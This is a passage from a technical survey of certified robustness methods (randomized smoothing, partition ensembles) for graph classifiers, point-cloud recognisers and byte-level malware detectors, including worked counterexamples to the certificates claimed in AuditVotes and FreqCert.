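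Limiting edges makes practical sense because a new account with hundreds of links is easy to notice. AGNNCert's node-centric certificate doesn't need such a limit. Smoothing doesn't need one either if it relies only on removing nodes, but with a removal probability of 0.9 it could then certify against at most six new accounts, and every honest account would also be cut off in 90% of the copies.

### Adding noise to some nodes only

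Hiding all of a node's features protects against an attacker who rewrites them completely. Less drastic noise is better suited to an attacker who can make only small changes to a few nodes. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, another 2023 paper from Scholten's group, proposes selecting nodes at random and adding noise only to their features. The other nodes stay unchanged, so the base classifier has some clean information in every copy.

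The noise can hide an attack only in copies where it selects every manipulated node. Suppose it selects each node with probability 0.9, the attacker controls one node, and the winning label has 97% of the votes. The node goes unselected in 10% of the copies, and in the worst case the winner loses all of those votes. Among the remaining 90%, the winner had at least 0.87 / 0.90 = 96.7% of the votes. With Gaussian noise on numerical features, the label keeps more than half of all votes for any change smaller than 1.69σ. Adding the same noise to every node would give 1.88σ for the same vote, so the hierarchical method has a slightly smaller radius, but its copies are cleaner. The loss in radius grows as the attacker manipulates more nodes. With seven, the noise selects them all in fewer than half the copies, and no certificate is possible.

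In the paper's experiments on image and node classification, the benefit of cleaner copies outweighed the loss, and the method gave better combinations of accuracy and certified robustness than earlier smoothing methods.

### One attack on all nodes at once

Certified accuracy for a graph is usually computed separately for each node, which allows a different attack on each node even though all the nodes share one graph. A collective certificate counts how many labels stay the same under any single attack.

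Suppose 100 accounts form ten unconnected groups of ten, and an attacker needs two changes inside a group to alter any of its labels but could then alter all ten. An attacker who can make four changes could alter any one account's label, so certifying the accounts separately guarantees none of them. But four changes can affect only two groups, so at least 80 of the 100 labels are safe under any one attack, though the certificate doesn't identify which 80.

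In a connected graph the groups overlap, but each prediction still depends only on nodes within K steps, so one change affects only nearby predictions. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues used this in *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2021) to combine single-node certificates into one optimisation problem, and solved it to find the attack that could overturn the most labels within the budget. On Citeseer, another citation network, the average number of feature changes they could certify rose from 7 to 351.

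A gain this large depends on attacks having local effects. Wang and colleagues made a similar change for poisoning and gained only about one percentage point. A collective certificate is also more useful to a platform that cares about its overall error rate than to a customer who wants to know whether one particular account is safe.

### Repairing the noisy graphs

All these methods improve the analysis or the choice of noise. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AuditVotes*, instead try to repair each noisy graph before the base classifier classifies it, then discard the classifier's low-confidence votes.

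The repair uses node features and assumes that linked nodes tend to resemble each other. In SimAug, the version that usually did best, a small trained model scores the similarity of every pair of nodes. The repair step then removes edges between the least similar nodes and adds edges between the most similar ones. It sets the two cut-offs from the noise rates, so that it removes roughly as many edges as the noise added and adds roughly as many as the noise removed. The similarities don't depend on the noisy edges, so they only need to be calculated once for all the copies.

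The sparsity-aware certificate holds for any base classifier, including one that repairs the graph before classifying it, so the repair needs no new proof. The table gives certified accuracy against 20 added or 20 deleted edges. The noise had p₋ = 0.6 and p₊ = 0.2 for additions, and p₋ = 0.8 and p₊ = 0 for deletions.

| Dataset | Attack | Sparsity-aware smoothing | With SimAug repair | With repair and confidence filter |
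|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 20 added | 14.7% | 70.9% | 72.6% |
| Cora-ML | 20 added | 14.0% | 71.2% | 71.3% |
| PubMed | 20 added | out of memory | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Citeseer | 20 deleted | 51.7% | 60.8% | 65.9% |
| Cora-ML | 20 deleted | 48.8% | 61.4% | 66.7% |
| PubMed | 20 deleted | 58.7% | 66.2% | 66.9% |

Lai and colleagues report a 409% improvement for Cora-ML with added edges. Most of that reflects the unrepaired classifier's accuracy of only 14%, which is what guessing among seven topics would give. A network that ignored the edges would do far better.

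The repaired classifier may not use the edges much either. With SimAug repair, accuracy on Citeseer was 70.9% both without an attack and with 20 added edges, and on PubMed it stayed at 80.0%. Since the added edges didn't lower accuracy, the votes probably depend mostly on features, either directly or through the edges that the repair step infers from them. This is a reasonable way to resist edge changes, but AuditVotes assumes that the attacker can't change features. A fraudster who edited a profile could alter the repair in every copy.

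Like ST-GPA's artificial edges, repair also helps partition ensembles, whose parts have too few edges. On Cora-ML with 20 parts, repair raised GNNCert's clean accuracy from 68.3% to 77.0% and its certified accuracy against seven edge changes from 65.1% to 74.2%.

The confidence filter discards a vote if the base classifier's score for its chosen label is below a threshold. This makes the remaining votes more uniform, which gives a larger radius. The threshold was 0.5 for deletions and 0.2 for additions. With seven classes the highest score can't be below 0.14, so a threshold of 0.2 probably discards few votes, which may be one reason the filter made so little difference for additions. On CIFAR-10 photographs with Gaussian noise and a threshold of 0.9, Lai and colleagues reported that the filter raised certified accuracy at distance 0.5 from 41.0% to 67.1%, with no extra training.

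### Why the share of retained votes is not enough

The reported gain on photographs came from an invalid certificate. In September 2026, Khilji and colleagues showed that the ordinary Gaussian formula does not hold when vote shares are calculated only from copies that pass a filter.

Suppose the filter discards nine out of ten noisy images and the classifier labels 90% of the rest "cat". The proof for Gaussian noise limits how quickly the probability of a fixed set of noisy images can change as the input moves. The set of images that pass the filter and are labelled "cat" has a probability of 0.09. AuditVotes divides this by the probability of passing the filter, 0.1, and puts the result, 0.9, into the formula. An attack can also change the probability of passing the filter, and the proof does not cover the ratio.

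A one-dimensional example shows the error. The input is a single number, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the filter keeps a noisy copy only if it is below −1 or above 1. Copies below −1 vote for label 0 and copies above 1 vote for label 1. At the input −0.1, the probabilities are:

| Outcome | Probability | Share of retained votes |
|---|---|---|
| kept, label 0 | 0.184 | 57.6% |
| kept, label 1 | 0.136 | 42.4% |
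| discarded | 0.680 | |

With the retained shares, the formula gives a radius of 0.191. But by symmetry the label changes at 0, which is only 0.1 away. At the input 0.01, well inside the supposed radius, label 1 wins.

Using the probabilities 0.184 and 0.136 in the formula instead corrects this and gives a radius of exactly 0.1. The classifier stays the same, because dividing both labels' probabilities by the same number doesn't change which is larger. The program keeps the discarded copies in the total when it calculates confidence bounds. The runner-up's probability needs its own upper bound, which the program can get either by counting the runner-up's votes or by subtracting the winning and discarded copies from the total. Khilji and colleagues use whichever bound is smaller.

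They also prove that no formula can certify robustness from the retained shares alone, because for any share between 50% and 100%, there are filters for which the label changes at an arbitrarily small distance.

To see whether this matters for a trained network, they ran AuditVotes' released image classifier, with its filter, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of 2,021 similar photographs. The figures are for distance 0.5 and noise with σ = 0.25.

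| Calculation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Retained shares, as in AuditVotes (invalid) | 60.07% | 44.14% |
| Corrected certificate, same filter | 32.02% | 17.52% |
| Ordinary smoothing, no filter | 39.17% | 23.95% |

With a valid calculation, the filter lowers certified accuracy. It discards about half of the noisy copies on CIFAR-10 and about two thirds on CIFAR-10.1, and those copies no longer count toward any label's probability. Khilji and colleagues tried nine thresholds and found that not filtering worked best.

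Khilji and colleagues then searched for failures. They selected 128 CIFAR-10.1 images by a fixed rule that ignored the classifier's output, and 107 of these had a positive radius under the AuditVotes calculation. For 12 of the 107, the search found an altered image inside the supposed radius that received a different label. The changes were between 86% and 99% as large as the radius. They confirmed each case with 250,000 fresh noisy copies each of the original and altered images, with an overall error probability of at most 0.1%. These 12 radii are therefore wrong, and sampling error doesn't explain why. The search can't show that the other radii are right, since a better search might find more failures.

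The retained shares do give a valid radius if the filter keeps a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Khilji and colleagues also designed a non-convex filter and proved a different bound for it. This method certified 892 of 2,000 images at distance 0.2, compared with 725 for the corrected count and 948 for smoothing without a filter.

### The same error in the graph theorem

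Khilji and colleagues examined only the image certificate. AuditVotes has a separate theorem for graphs, which states that the sparsity-aware certificate remains valid with any filter that depends only on the noisy graph. The same objection applies to this theorem.

The proof compares how likely a noisy graph Z is to come from the original graph G and from the attacked graph G′, given that Z passes the filter. If K(G) is the probability that a noisy copy of G passes, the correct ratio is

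[ P(Z from G) / P(Z from G′) ] × [ K(G′) / K(G) ].

The proof in AuditVotes leaves out the second factor. After filtering, the probabilities of the remaining graphs must be divided by their total so that they add up to one again. This total is K(G) for the original graph and K(G′) for the attacked graph, and an attack can make the two differ. Lai and colleagues argue that the filter can't affect the likelihood of Z because the noise treats all existing edges alike and all missing edges alike, but that argument applies to the probabilities before filtering.

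A graph with a single edge is enough to refute the theorem. Let the edge link accounts 1 and 2, and let the noise delete each edge with probability 0.9 and never add any. The base classifier and its filter follow three rules:

- If the noisy graph contains any edge other than 1–2, vote "fraud".
- If it contains only the edge 1–2, vote "honest".
- If it has no edges, discard the vote.

On the original graph, every retained vote is for "honest", so the theorem certifies robustness to six added edges. If the attacker adds one edge, it survives in 10% of the copies, and these vote "fraud". In the other 90%, the original edge survives one time in ten, so 9% of all copies vote "honest". "Fraud" wins by 10% to 9%, so the true radius is zero.

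Counting all copies gives the right answer here too. On the original graph, "honest" has probability 0.10 and "fraud" has probability 0. With one added edge, "honest" keeps at least 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09, while "fraud" could gain up to 0.10. Because 0.10 is greater than 0.09, the corrected certificate does not certify even one added edge.

This artificial example shows that the published proof supports none of the AuditVotes results with the confidence filter, though it doesn't show how many of the graph radii are too large. The results with repair alone are unaffected, and repair accounts for nearly all of the gain for added edges. For deleted edges, the best proved figures are 60.8% on Citeseer and 66.2% on PubMed, both with SimAug, and 63.7% on Cora-ML, where a simpler repair without a trained model did better. A valid calculation for the filtered votes would need the number of discarded copies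 for each node, and might well give results below these figures, as it did for photographs.

### Discarding votes in a partition ensemble

A partition ensemble can discard votes safely because its proof relies on counts of parts instead of probabilities. Without a filter, altering one part reduces the margin between the winner and the runner-up by at most two votes. With a filter, an attack can also cause a vote for the winner to be discarded, or turn a discarded vote into a vote for the runner-up, but either change reduces the margin by only one. The margin theorem therefore still holds unchanged, provided that the margin is the difference between the raw vote counts. PointCert already relies on this, since parts that contain no points cast no vote.

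Suppose an ensemble has 400 parts, of which 200 vote "honest", 50 vote "fraud" and 150 are discarded. The margin is 150 votes, so altering 75 parts could at worst produce a tie at 125 votes each. Converting the votes to percentages first would repeat the error. "Honest" has 80% of the retained votes and "fraud" 20%, and applying these shares to all 400 parts would give a margin of 240 and a false radius of 120.

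A filter adds one to the margin for each vote it discards for the runner-up and subtracts one for each vote it discards for the winner, so it helps only when it discards more votes for the runner-up. If the 150 discarded parts would have voted 60 for "honest" and 90 for "fraud", the full vote would have been 260 to 140, and the filter raised the margin from 120 to 150. If they would have voted 90 for "honest" and 60 for "fraud", the filter lowered the margin from 180 to 150. Lai and colleagues applied only the repair step to GNNCert, so the effect of a confidence filter on its margins is still untested.

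## Why do the two methods protect point clouds against different attacks?

In a point cloud, unlike a graph, changing one point leaves the others unchanged, so it is easy to bound an attack by the number of points it changes. But an attacker can also shift every point slightly. Methods that vote on small samples of points can withstand large changes to a few points, while methods that add noise to the coordinates can withstand small changes to every point.

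### Random subsets of points

PointGuard (Liu et al., 2021) draws random subsets of k points from a cloud of n points, classifies each subset and returns the most common label. It is a form of randomized ablation, but it leaves out the other points instead of marking them as hidden. The number of points in the cloud can therefore change, so the certificate can cover added and deleted points.

Suppose an attacker adds r points. A random subset of the attacked cloud contains none of them with probability q = C(n, k) / C(n + r, k), and it is then an ordinary random subset of the original. As with noise that deletes edges, the winner keeps at least q·pA and the runner-up gets at most q·pB + (1 − q). The label is safe if

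pA − pB > C(n + r, k) / C(n, k) − 1.

Deleting points does less damage, because every subset of the smaller cloud is also a subset of the original, and the base classifier gives it the same label as before. The attack only removes the subsets that contained a deleted point. In the worst case these all voted for the winner, so the label is safe if

pA − pB > 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k).

A modified point both removes old subsets and creates new ones, which doubles the right-hand side and gives the ablation formula. For a cloud of 2,048 points, subsets of 16 and a vote of 0.90 to 0.05, the three conditions give very different radii:

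| Attack | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| modify points | 69 points |
| add points | 79 points |
| delete points | 228 points |

For this vote, mixing all three attacks gives an attacker no advantage over only modifying points, so the radius for mixed attacks is also 69.

Liu and colleagues tested PointGuard on ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories. Their base classifier was PointNet, a network that processes each point separately and then keeps the largest value of each feature across all points. With subsets of 16 points, PointGuard's certified accuracy was 69.7% against 30 arbitrarily modified points. An existing attack of the same size reduced an ordinary PointNet's accuracy to zero.

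### Parts chosen by a hash

PointCert, Zhang and colleagues' partition ensemble, uses disjoint parts instead of random subsets. A modified point counts twice because changing its coordinates changes its hash, which usually moves it from one part to another and so alters both. With 400 parts, about one random modification in 400 leaves the point in the same part, but an attacker can easily avoid these.

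A modified point counts only once in PointGuard, which also benefits from overlapping subsets. If PointCert divides 2,048 points into 128 parts of about 16 points each, a unanimous vote certifies the prediction against 32 modified points. PointGuard with subsets of 16 points can certify it against up to 86. PointCert also gains nothing when the attacker only deletes points, because a part that loses a point becomes a new input that the base classifier has not yet classified.

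In return, PointCert's guarantee is deterministic. Fixing the random seed would make PointGuard's guarantee deterministic too, but Zhang and colleagues found that its certified accuracy was then low. When the seed is known, one added point can affect every subset in the worst case.

PointCert's base classifier has to recognise objects from small parts, and Zhang and colleagues consider three ways a company might supply such a classifier to a customer:

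- The company trains it on whole clouds, and the customer applies it directly to the parts. This gave the lowest certified accuracy.
- The company trains it on parts, which gave the highest.
- The company trains it on whole clouds, and the customer puts a completion network in front of it. This came in between.

The completion network receives the few points in a part and produces a full cloud, which the classifier labels. The network is trained both to match the real object and to produce clouds that the classifier labels correctly. The match is measured by the average distance from each produced point to the nearest real point and from each real point to the nearest produced one. Zhang and colleagues gave the correct-labelling goal a weight of 0.0005. With much less weight, the classifier mislabelled more of the completed clouds, and with much more, the clouds stopped resembling the objects.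 Certified accuracy fell in both cases.

A customer who can only query the company's classifier cannot train the completion network against it directly. Zhang and colleagues instead trained the network against an imitation of the classifier, which they built from the classifier's answers, and certified accuracy was similar. Starting from a completion network already trained on other objects also helped.

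Adding the completion network doesn't require a new proof, because the network uses only the points in one part. A part that the attacker hasn't changed therefore produces the same completed cloud and the same vote. ST-GPA's guarantee holds with artificial edges for the same reason.

### Moving every point by a millionth

Suppose a sensor error moves every point in a cloud of 10,000 by a millionth of the object's radius. The change is invisible, but it gives every point new coordinates and so a new hash. This counts as 10,000 modifications, and an ensemble that splits the cloud into 400 parts can certify against at most 100. PointGuard can't certify the prediction either, because every subset it samples now contains only modified points.

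Rounding the coordinates before hashing would keep most points in their parts. This alone would not restore the guarantee, because the base classifier would still receive the moved coordinates and might change its prediction. Its input would have to be rounded too.

If both used coordinates rounded to two decimal places, moving each coordinate by up to a millionth would change the rounded value only for coordinates within a millionth of a rounding boundary. That is about one coordinate in 5,000, or roughly six points in a cloud of 10,000. The earlier vote of 310 to 40 withstands 67 modified points, so it would withstand this attack. But moving each coordinate by up to one ten-thousandth would change about 600 points, far more than the vote can withstand.

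Gaussian smoothing handles such movements easily. Moving 10,000 points by a millionth each gives a total L2 change of 0.000001 × √10,000 = 0.0001. With σ = 0.25, a label is safe against this if its probability is above 50.02%. *3DeformRS* (Pérez et al., 2022) measured average certified radii between 0.07 and 0.10 for four kinds of network on ModelNet40, using 1,024 points per object. A radius of 0.10 allows every point to move by about 0.003 at once. The networks had not been trained on Gaussian noise, and such training would probably have increased these radii.

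### From a distance to a number of points

Smoothing has the opposite weakness. If an attacker moves t points by at most λ each, the L2 size is at most λ√t. The number of arbitrarily modified points that an L2 radius of δ covers is therefore

⌊ δ² / λ² ⌋.

Points inside a sphere of radius 1 can move by up to 2. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 0.95, and 0.95² / 2² = 0.23, which rounds down to zero. The certificate doesn't cover a single arbitrarily modified point. The result is quite different if something limits how far points can move. For a radius of 0.9:

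| Furthest a point may move | Modified points covered |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8,100 |
| 0.1 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 |

More copies would hardly help. With σ = 0.25, the procedure would need about 10¹⁶ copies, all with the same label, to certify a prediction against one point moving by 2. With 100,000 copies, σ would have to be at least 0.53, and noise of that size in every coordinate blurs most of an object's shape.

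Liu et al. and Zhang et al. use even larger values of λ, taking 2√3 (about 3.46) for ModelNet40, the diagonal of a cube with sides of length 2. They compare their methods with smoothing at σ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25 respectively, and at those noise levels the conversion gives zero points for any realistic number of copies. The zeros they report for smoothing therefore follow from the arithmetic, and even a perfect base classifier would get the same result. If the attacker can place points anywhere in space, λ has no limit and the conversion is useless, but PointGuard and PointCert don't need such a limit.

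Gaussian smoothing also has no direct answer to added or deleted points, since its proof compares two clouds with the same number of coordinates.

A defender can get both kinds of certificate from one vote by adding Gaussian noise to the cloud and then drawing a random subset. The PointGuard proof holds for any base classifier, including one that adds noise to its input, and the Gaussian proof also holds for one that uses only 16 of the noisy points. With σ = 0.05 and a vote of 0.90 to 0.05, the same votes certify the prediction against either 69 arbitrarily modified points or any movement of the points with an L2 norm up to 0.073, but not against both attacks together. Accuracy would be lower because each copy would be both sparse and noisy, and neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested this combination.

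PointCert can't use the Gaussian proof in this way. Adding random noise before hashing would put the points in different parts each time, so PointCert would lose its deterministic guarantee.

### Grouping points by frequency

In November 2025, a method called FreqCert appeared to give an ensemble of parts a distance certificate. Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, group points by their role in the object's overall shape, which they expect to change little when the points move slightly. The method works as follows:

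1. Link each point to its nearest neighbours, with more weight on closer pairs. From this graph, compute a series of patterns over the points, ordered from those that vary slowly across the object to those that vary quickly. These patterns are the graph's frequencies. (Mathematically, they are the eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian.)
2. Keep the 128 slowest patterns. A point's dominant frequency is the pattern with the largest squared value at that point.
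3. Divide the 128 frequencies into 32 bands. For each band, draw 128 points at random, favouring those whose dominant frequency is close to the band's centre.
4. Classify each of the 32 groups and return the most common label.

Zhou and colleagues report that FreqCert has nonzero certified accuracy up to an L2 distance of 0.12 on ModelNet40 with 1,024 points per object, compared with 0.02 for randomized smoothing. They describe FreqCert as the first certification framework for continuous L2 changes to point clouds, although Pérez and colleagues had published L2 radii for Gaussian noise three years earlier.

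### Why the frequency certificate fails

FreqCert's proof is meant to show that most points keep their dominant frequency after a small movement and so stay in the same groups. The conclusion is that the groups' votes stay the same too. But the points in those groups have moved, so the base classifier receives different inputs, and nothing in the proof limits how it responds to them. PointCert's proof works because an untouched part is identical before and after the attack.

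Shifting the whole object shows the problem. Suppose the base classifier labels a group "chair" if its average height is above zero and "table" otherwise, and all 32 groups have an average height of 0.0005. Every group votes "chair". Moving every point down by 0.001, a change with an L2 size of 0.032, doesn't alter the distances between points, so the graph, the frequencies and the band weights stay the same. But all 32 groups now vote "table", even if the method draws the same points for each group as before.

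The theorem places no conditions on the base classifier, so it would have to cover this one. The same failure occurs at any distance, however small, if the average heights start close enough to zero. The stability of the groups alone therefore cannot guarantee any positive radius.

The formula for the radius also ignores the votes. It is

R = (Δλ·√K / 8) · √( g₁² + g₂² + … + g²ₚ₊₁ )

where K is the number of frequencies kept and Δλ is the gap between two neighbouring eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian. The g's are the smallest "spectral margins", which are meant to measure how far each point is from changing bands, and p is the number of points that may change bands. A vote of 32 to 0 and a vote of 17 to 15 get the same radius, although changing one vote turns the second into a tie. Zhou and colleagues allow up to 15 of the 32 groups to change. With a vote of 31 to 1, that many changes can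 already produce a tie.

There are further errors in the argument that points keep their frequencies:

- A point keeps its dominant frequency as long as the movement doesn't close the gap between that frequency's strength and the next one's. Zhou and colleagues derive a minimum gap of g·Δλ / (4√K), but a later step needs g·Δλ / (2√K), twice as much. Even that isn't enough, because the dominant frequency can weaken while its rival strengthens. Allowing for both would require four times the gap they derived.
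- When they add up the movements of several points, √K moves from the denominator to the numerator. This makes the final radius K/2 times as large as the limits for individual points justify. For K = 128, the factor is 64, which would reduce a radius of 0.12 to 0.0019.
- The spectral margin is the distance from a point's dominant frequency to the nearest band centre, including the centre of its own band. With the paper's settings the centres are 2, 6, 10 and so on, so a point with dominant frequency 6 has a margin of zero, although it is in the middle of its band. Sixteen such points are enough to make the whole radius zero.
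- The proof keeps the frequency patterns fixed while the points move. In the actual method, moving the points changes the graph and therefore the patterns.

A quarter of the 128 frequencies are band centres and each cloud has 1,024 points, so the zero margins make it unlikely that the published accuracy curves come from the formula as printed. A smaller constant and a better definition of the margin might fix some of these errors, but the limit on the base classifier would still be missing.

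The version in the AAAI proceedings, published on 14 March 2026, does not fix these problems. Zhou and colleagues state both theorems there unchanged and refer to the 2025 version for the proofs. The conference's page for the paper shows no correction.

The tests against actual attacks don't depend on the proof. Under a standard gradient-based attack at an L2 distance of 1.25, FreqCert with PointNet was 78.9% accurate, compared with 74.8% for DUP-Net, a defence that removes outlying points and then fills in the cloud. But Zhou and colleagues don't describe adapting the attack to their grouping step, so a stronger attack might reduce accuracy much further.

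A valid distance certificate would need a radius for each part's vote, which could come from an analysis of the network's weights. If the parts are disjoint and keep their members, an attacker who wants to change several votes must move the points in each of those parts beyond that part's radius. The squares of these distances add up to the square of the total L2 size. If every part had a radius of 0.05 and the attacker had to change 100 votes, the total L2 size would have to be at least 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. Points that switch parts would need separate treatment, as in the rounding example.

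### Does smoothing apply to point clouds?

Zhou and colleagues argue that randomized smoothing cannot reliably certify point clouds because it needs a fixed number of coordinates, and because small movements can change which points are neighbours or which points a preprocessing step removes. The fixed number is a restriction when an attacker adds or deletes points, but the L2 attacks in their paper only move points. Changes in neighbours don't matter either, because the Gaussian proof allows the base classifier to be any function, however abruptly its output changes. Preprocessing can count as part of the base classifier, as long as it comes after the noise.

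The experimental evidence also contradicts them. Pérez and colleagues' average radii of 0.07 to 0.10 are well above the 0.02 at which smoothing's certified accuracy drops to zero in the FreqCert comparison. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) also certified PointNet and another point cloud network, using a version of smoothing that accounts for symmetries such as rotation.

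The low figure of 0.02 probably reflects a poor base classifier. Zhou and colleagues used σ = 0.5, where a label needs only 51.6% of the votes for a radius of 0.02, and almost no object reached that share. Liu and colleagues had used the same noise level on ModelNet40 because it gave smoothing about the same clean accuracy as PointGuard, so networks can learn to recognise these objects despite the noise. The FreqCert paper describes training on frequency-based groups for its own method but no training on noisy clouds for the smoothing baseline.

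### Rotations and other deformations

Rotating an object by 3° can move a point on its edge by 0.05. Over 1,024 points, the L2 size of the change can be as much as 1.7, far larger than the Gaussian radii above. But a rotation around a fixed axis has only one unknown, the angle, so a certificate can cover a range of angles directly.

*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) does this by analysing the weights of PointNet. Its system, 3DCertify, calculates upper and lower limits for every coordinate over a range of angles and follows these limits through the network. The limits become loose when PointNet takes the maximum over all points, so 3DCertify takes the maximum over groups of up to ten values at a time, which allows tighter limits. It also splits large ranges of angles into pieces of 2° and certifies each one. For clouds of 64 points, it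 certified rotations of up to 60° in either direction around the vertical axis for 95.7% of correctly classified objects. For rotations of up to 5° around all three axes, the figure was 58.7%.

The same analysis can cover points that move independently. On a network trained for this purpose, 3DCertify certified 94.9% of correctly classified clouds of 2,048 points against any movement of up to 0.01 in each coordinate. The network's clean accuracy was 77.4%. This guarantee is deterministic and covers the movement of a millionth that defeats PointCert.

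3DeformRS, by Pérez and colleagues, applies smoothing to the rotation angle instead of the coordinates. The base classifier votes on copies rotated by random angles. If the angles are uniform between −γ and γ, the certified angle is γ(pA − pB), because the ranges of angles before and after the attack overlap. The method handles twisting, shearing and tapering similarly, with Gaussian noise. The table gives the percentage of objects each method classifies correctly for rotations of 3° around the vertical axis.

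| Points per object | 3DCertify | 3DeformRS |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| 64 | 93.5% | 97.8% |
| 256 | 66.7% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 37.1% | 100% |

3DCertify's bounds become looser as the maximum is taken over more points, while the smoothing formula doesn't depend on the number of points. However, the comparison favours 3DeformRS in some ways. 3DCertify certifies the network itself with certainty, and in this test it didn't split the range of angles. 3DeformRS certifies the smoothed classifier with an error probability of 0.1% for each noise level. Pérez and colleagues chose the best of up to 18 noise levels separately for each object, so the chance of error for the chosen radius could be as high as 1.8%. Each noise level also defines a different classifier, and a deployed system would have to use one rule fixed before the object arrives.

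These radii depend heavily on training. PointNet's average certified rotation around the vertical axis was 2.64 radians (about 151°) on ModelNet40, where it was trained with random rotations, but only 0.30 radians (17°) on a set of real scans, where it was trained without them.

Other researchers also adapted smoothing to particular deformations. *TPC* (2022) raised certified accuracy from 20.3% to 83.8% for twists of up to 20° in either direction. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) extended rotation certificates to labels for individual points, such as those on an aeroplane's wing, but accuracy fell quickly because the network had not been trained on rotated objects.

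These certificates cover only the listed deformations. If an attacker rotates an object by 1° and adds one point, a certificate for rotations up to 60° doesn't apply, because the result is not a rotation of the original. PointCert doesn't cover this attack either, because the rotation changes nearly every point's hash.

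## How do the methods carry over to text, programs, tables and sets of examples?

Inserting one symbol into a sequence shifts all the later ones, just as a small rotation of a point cloud can move nearly every point. The natural measure of change for sequences is therefore the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other.

Inserting a symbol shifts the position of every later symbol, which defeats both voting methods in their simplest form. If a partition ensemble puts symbols 1 to 100 in the first part, 101 to 200 in the second and so on, one symbol inserted at the start changes every part. Randomized smoothing has the same problem if its noise replaces random symbols with blanks and leaves the blanks in place. Every noisy copy of a 200-symbol text then has 200 places, while every noisy copy of the text with one insertion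 has 201. No copy of one can match a copy of the other, so nothing about the votes on the altered text follows from the votes on the original.

### Deleting symbols at random

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes random symbols from each copy of the input and closes the gaps. The copies then vary in length and no longer show where each symbol stood. For example, "transfer" and "xtransfer" can both produce "tnfr".

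Suppose the noise deletes each symbol with probability p, the winning label has a share μ of the votes, and the attacker substitutes r symbols. The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. With probability pʳ, the noise deletes all r of the affected symbols. What remains comes only from symbols that the two sequences share, so such copies are equally likely from either sequence.
2. The other copies of the original, a share of 1 − pʳ, contain at least one affected symbol. In the worst case they all voted for the winner.
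3. Copies that contain none of these symbols and voted for the winner therefore have a share of at least μ − (1 − pʳ), and they have the same share on the attacked sequence.

The label keeps its majority if μ − 1 + pʳ is above one half, which gives a radius of

r = ⌊ log(1.5 − μ) / log p ⌋.

For a mixture of edits, the proof uses the longest common subsequence, the longest string of symbols that appears in both sequences in the same order. The substitution formula covers every mixture of r edits, so the noise only needs to delete symbols. Huang and colleagues could not use the Neyman–Pearson lemma to find the exact worst case, partly because the same copy can arise in several ways (deleting any one letter of "aaa" gives "aa"), which makes likelihoods hard to compare. The resulting bound is valid but may be smaller than necessary.

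If the attacker can make only one kind of edit, the radius may be larger. With p = 0.995 and 95% of the votes, the formulas give:

| Attacker may | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| insert, delete and substitute | 119 symbols |
| only insert | 128 symbols |
| only delete | 459 symbols |

The paper's table of formulas is easy to misread because it counts the edits needed to turn the attacked sequence back into the original. Its row for insertions therefore applies to an attacker who deletes symbols. Applying that row to an attacker who inserts symbols would give a false radius of 459 insertions.

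Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware detection, using MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. The ordinary network was 98.9% accurate on Sleipnir2, a set of Windows programs. The last column below is the radius that the formula gives for a unanimous vote.

| Bytes deleted | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius (bytes) | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
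| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

At least half of the files received an almost unanimous vote, so the median depends almost entirely on the deletion rate. So much deletion does surprisingly little harm, given that a 250,000-byte program keeps about 1,250 scattered bytes at a deletion rate of 99.5%. Accuracy fell much more on a second dataset, VTFeed, where deleting 99% of the bytes reduced it from 98.9% to 86.9%.

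A scanner can also favour one label. Malware authors want malicious files to look harmless and rarely want the reverse, so the scanner might flag a file when only 5% of the copies look malicious. A unanimous vote for "malicious" would then withstand 597 edits instead of 138. Adjusting the threshold this way shrinks the radius for harmless files, but Huang and colleagues used it to raise the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without losing accuracy.

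These radii are small compared with real attacks, which often add thousands of bytes. Of the six published attacks Huang and colleagues tested, four went well beyond the certified distance. Four of the six still succeeded less often against RS-Del than against the undefended network, but that result doesn't follow from the certificate.

### Voting on windows of a program

An attacker who adds thousands of bytes usually puts them in one place, which suits a partition ensemble. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapts window-based voting to MalConv. The method pads or trims each file to a fixed length, cuts it into windows of equal size, and takes a vote across them. Overwriting consecutive bytes changes only the windows that contain them. But inserting one byte near the start shifts every byte after it, which may change the vote of every later window.

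*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) limits the shift by using the structure of Windows programs. A program file consists of a header and several sections, such as code and data. The detector adds zeros to the end of each part until its length is a multiple of the window size. If an attacker adds a new section, the existing sections still fill the same windows. The new windows can add votes for "harmless" but can't remove votes for "malicious", so each reduces the margin by one vote instead of two.

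With 512-byte windows, the detector was 96.1% accurate on unattacked files, compared with 97.0% for ordinary MalConv. Certified accuracy was 94.9% against an inserted payload a tenth the size of the file, and 85.6% against a payload half the size of the file. For a 200,000-byte program, a tenth is 20,000 bytes, far more than RS-Del can certify.

However, the guarantee does not cover every insertion attack. A byte inserted in the middle of a section still shifts the rest of that section. A new section also needs an entry in the file's header, which may change the header's vote, but the theorem assumes that the file differs only in the payload.

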